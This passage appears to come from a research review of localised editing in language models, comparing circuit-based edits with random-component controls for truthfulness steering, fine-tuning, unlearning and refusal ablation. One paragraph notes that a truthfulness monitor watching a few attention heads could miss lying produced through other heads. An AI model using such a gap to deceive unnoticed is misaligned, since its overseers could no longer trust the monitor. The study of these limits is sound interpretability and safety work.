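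They multiplied a score for truthfulness by a score for informativeness, because a model that never gives a definite answer is truthful but useless. Steering the 16 chosen heads with ITI worked far better than steering 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The random heads may have failed because they got a worse edit, so this control may not be as well matched as it looks. ITI computes its steering directions from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. If the classifier does badly on a head, the steering direction for that head is likely to be mostly noise.

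To make the comparison fairer, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer true answers over false ones, allowing only changes of the form

change to the residual stream = (a · o) × Wb

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that writes those outputs into the residual stream. The vectors a and b are learned during training. The product a · o sets the strength of the edit for each token, and b sets the edit's direction. Keeping b at zero for all other heads confined the edit to the chosen ones.

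With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as all the heads trained together. But so did many of the random sets, including ones that had failed under ITI. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training every head, and the classifier had not done well on any of those five.

In the "single head" edits, only b has to be zero outside the chosen head, so the strength a · o can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. An edit could use the other heads to detect when a false answer is likely, and use the chosen head only to push against it. This makes it less surprising that edits to random heads succeeded.

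It doesn't fix the original control, though, which tested the quality of the steering directions as well as the choice of heads. The comparison with random heads in CausalDetox has the same problem, because that method also computes each head's steering from the head's own activations.

The 16 chosen heads did keep a small lead on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers. They may have some special role in how the model rates answers, but they have none in controlling what it writes.

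Wang and Veitch also point out that "localised" has several meanings, from the weakest, that an edit at a location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit proves, to the strongest, that the location is unique or at least necessary. A developer who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads needs it to be localised in something close to the strongest sense, because otherwise a change in other heads could make the model lie without the monitor detecting it.

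### Circuits move during fine-tuning

Neither study used automated circuit discovery, but *Navigating by Old Maps* did. It observes that a circuit describes the model before the edit, and that fine-tuning then changes the model. A component that matters little at first may be essential by the end. If the editor has frozen it, fine-tuning has to work through other components.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one task at a time and repeatedly extracted the circuit as training went on. The components were individual weight matrices in attention heads and MLP blocks. To measure movement, they used

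circuit distance = sum over all edges of |edge's effect before training − edge's effect now|

The attention components generally moved more than the MLP components. On the induction task, which requires copying an earlier pattern, the distance was 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for MLPs. On zsRE, a collection of factual questions, it was 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵ for MLPs. On a task about gendered pronouns, however, the MLPs moved slightly more. Circuits moved even when the researchers trained the model only on examples it already got right.

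They then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B. One trained the 800 components in the task's circuit, another trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, and the third trained everything. In each case the model also had to keep its ability to answer OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Training the circuit gave better results than training everything, but not substantially better results than training random components. They suggest that having fewer weights to adjust makes it easier to optimise for two tasks at once.

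The same comparison for unlearning gave these results. Forgetting is 100% minus accuracy on the task to be forgotten, and the last column is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Task to forget | Components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
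| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Editing random components achieved nearly all of the circuit edit's improvement over full fine-tuning for induction and about three-fifths of it for biology, where editing the circuit added another 2 points. Full fine-tuning removed the least biology knowledge but also did the least damage to OpenBookQA performance, so it is not clearly worse for biology.

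*Navigating by Old Maps* attributes the difference between the two tasks to where each is stored. Factual knowledge depends more on MLP blocks, which contain most of the model's parameters. Circuits there change less during training, so a factual circuit found before training is still fairly accurate afterwards. Skills such as induction depend more on attention. The induction circuit contained 75% of the attention components and 6% of the MLP components, compared with 37% and 56% for the factual task, zsRE.

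Locating the circuit may be useful for unlearning factual knowledge, where circuits happen to move little, though the 2-point gain here is small. The paper calls the reported success of localised unlearning an illusion because most tests use such knowledge, but that seems too harsh. Its explanation suggests that localisation will help least with behaviours that depend mainly on attention heads, and the sycophancy experiments suggest that sycophancy may be one of them.

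### Larger circuits and future circuits

Circuits had only a tiny average advantage over random sets when the same study varied the number of components instead of using only 800. Across nine sizes tested on arithmetic, from 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy averaged 73.7% for circuits and 73.4% for random sets. The study reports that circuits of 3,000 to 3,500 components did better than random sets, but a circuit of that size contains nearly 80% of the model's components, so training it is almost the same as full fine-tuning.

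A more promising reply is to look for the circuit that the model will have after training. The researchers first fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic and extracted its circuit. They then went back to the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. This gave clearly higher accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA than training the circuit found before fine-tuning. But the method requires fine-tuning the whole model first, and an editor who has done that may have little reason to train it again.

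The paper suggests that gradient-based searches such as EAP already partly predict how fine-tuning will change the circuit, since fine-tuning also follows gradients. On arithmetic, EAP's circuits changed less during training than those from ACDC or edge pruning. However, accuracy was no higher with EAP than with edge pruning (73% against 74%).

Three of the same researchers tried to predict the later circuit without the full training run. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start with a very short trial, one pass through 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate. This slightly changes the weights and shows in which direction training is heading. They then estimate how each weight's importance would change if training continued that way:

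predicted importance = current importance + ½ × (rate of change now + rate of change at the projected end) × K

K is the number of these small steps to project ahead. Suppose a weight's importance is 0.10 and is rising by 0.002 per step, and the estimated rate at the end of the projection is 0.006 per step. The average of the two rates is 0.004, so with K = 50 the predicted importance is 0.10 + 0.004 × 50, or 0.30. Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so the method averages the prediction over ten values of K.

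The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7B after fine-tuning. In the first two columns, training could change either only the top 20% of weights or all of them. The last column is for a version of LoRA that gives more capacity to the more important weight matrices.

| How the weights were chosen | Logic | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 76.4% |
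| By importance in the original model | 87.5% | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| By importance after the short trial | 92.8% | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| By predicted importance | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The 15.7% for training every weight suggests the settings didn't suit full fine-tuning, so random selection is a better comparison. Selecting by importance in the original model beat random selection by 12 points on arithmetic but did slightly worse on logic. Selecting by predicted importance did much better on both. Most of the gain on arithmetic came from the short trial alone, although the full prediction had a larger advantage on problems with more digits or more steps.

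These experiments taught the model tasks with short answers and did not remove any behaviour. Applying the idea to removal would also change which circuit to look for. If the edit trains a model to refuse, for example, the circuit that matters after training is the one for refusing, which may have little in common with the circuit that produced the unwanted answers.

### Planting facts in known weights

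If editing a located component works no better than editing a random one, the search may have found the wrong component. Researchers can rule this out by planting a fact in weights they chose themselves.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, did this with the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups, three to forget and three to retain. In most of the model's layers, they let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the weights. They then applied existing unlearning methods and checked whether these changed the weights assigned to the forget set. They scored this by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect precision.

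In a 1-billion-parameter model that had memorised email addresses, SimNPO was the most precise existing method, but it scored only 0.515 for precision. It trains all the weights, and it removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as any method tested. An edit can therefore succeed without concentrating on the weights that store the information, so its success doesn't show where the information was stored.

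Boglioni and colleagues also trained a version that could change only the correct weights. It scored 0.915 for precision, forgot well and kept most of the model's other abilities. It was also the most durable edit, leaking fewer of the forgotten email addresses than the other methods after further training on other people's details.

This is probably the best evidence that the right location can help, although SimNPO was equally durable for phone numbers and driver's licences. SimNPO also used a different training objective, and no control trained a random set of weights of the same size. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the objective, or from training only some of the weights, whichever they are.

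Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, obtained a less encouraging result from a similar set-up. They planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its ordinary weights or in an added LoRA correction. Their search located the facts with an AUC of 0.981. They then tried to remove 36 facts by editing each of the two places. Editing the LoRA correction worked better for 35 of them, wherever the fact was stored. Editing where the fact was actually stored worked better for only 17, about what chance would predict.

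Qian and colleagues also compared ways of choosing about 6 million weights for unlearning facts in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Judging by the reported differences, a random choice did better than seven of the nine other existing rules under both training objectives tested. Their own rule ranks weights by the predicted effect of the actual update instead of by where the fact seems to be stored. It did better than most of the others, but under the two objectives it beat the random choice by only 0.005 and 0.007, compared with 0.136 and 0.298 for the worst rule.

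The two studies of planted facts do not necessarily conflict. Qian and colleagues scored each edit straight after training, while the clearest advantage in *LACUNA* was in how well the edit lasted. An edit almost anywhere may stop a model from stating a fact, but removing the fact for good may require changing the weights that store it. The evidence for this is still limited, particularly since editing random components worked almost as well as editing the fact-lookup components in Guo and colleagues' relearning test.

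### Switching off the rows that a search selects

The results for ablation favour localisation more clearly. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one output number, and setting the row to zero sets that number to zero. Two of the researchers, Seth and Sankarapu, had also worked on C-ΔΘ, which lacked a random control.

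They first switched off the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important to general language in Llama-3.1-8B. If the ranking is right, this should do little harm. The table gives perplexity afterwards (lower is better). The stability column shows how closely a ranking based on 8 texts matched one based on 128, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
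| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weight size × input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |

Relevance propagation traces a model's output back through its layers and divides the credit among the components. The two most stable methods in the table were by far the worst at finding unimportant rows. An editor who repeats a search and gets the same answer each time therefore learns little about whether that answer is right.

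Next, the researchers tried to make models refuse harmful requests. They scored each row by how much more it promoted compliance with harmful prompts than with similar harmless ones, and lowered the score if the row was important to general language. They then switched off the highest-scoring rows, without any training.

The matched control switched off as many rows in each layer as the method did, but with the rows chosen at random. This rules out the possibility that the method merely found the right layers. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B with rows chosen by relevance propagation. The random figures are averages over three draws.

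| Category | Rows switched off | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Sexual content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

These gaps are far larger than any between located and random components in *Navigating by Old Maps*. But some of the difference may come from damage to the model. The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate-speech prompts, so switching off random rows made it refuse less often. In the medical and legal cases, switching off even the chosen rows reduced the model's GSM8K score to about zero. A model in that state may fail to refuse simply because it can't write a sensible answer.

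A separate test used the best settings for random selection, but the refusal rate still did not exceed 38% in any category. The choice of rows therefore matters, although the edits' side effects would make them hard to use. For hate speech and crime, the edits lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22 to 34 points. On harmless requests that look suspicious, they raised the refusal rate from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

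The chosen rows are also far from unique. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both produced refusals, but their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06. If each method chose 100 rows, the two sets would share 6 to 11. Which method worked better depended on the model and the category. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that the chosen rows are enough to cause refusal and random rows are not, but they do not claim to have found the only rows responsible.

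### Why ablation and training give different results

Ablating a random component that isn't involved in the behaviour should do little beyond general damage, which is probably why random rows did so badly in RESCUE's ablation tests.

Training, by contrast, can give such a component a new function, just as head B could be trained to cancel head A. The lowest-ranked channels in C-ΔΘ's test on Gemma-3-4B are an example. Successful ablation is therefore better evidence of how the original model worked than successful fine-tuning.

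How much the location matters also depends on the size of the edit. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared editing located components with editing random sets of the same size, using the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. At small and medium sizes, editing the located components generally lowered accuracy much more. The gap narrowed as the edits grew, because a larger random set is more likely to include components that matter. A random 80% of a model, for example, will contain about 80% of any circuit, so a large edit is a poor test of whether a search found the right place.

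There is fairly good evidence that restricting an edit to a subset of components helps, at least compared with full fine-tuning on two competing objectives. But editing a random selection of components can often give much of that benefit without a circuit search. To show that the circuit itself contributed, an editor needs a matched control that uses components from the same layers and is tuned as carefully as the circuit edit.
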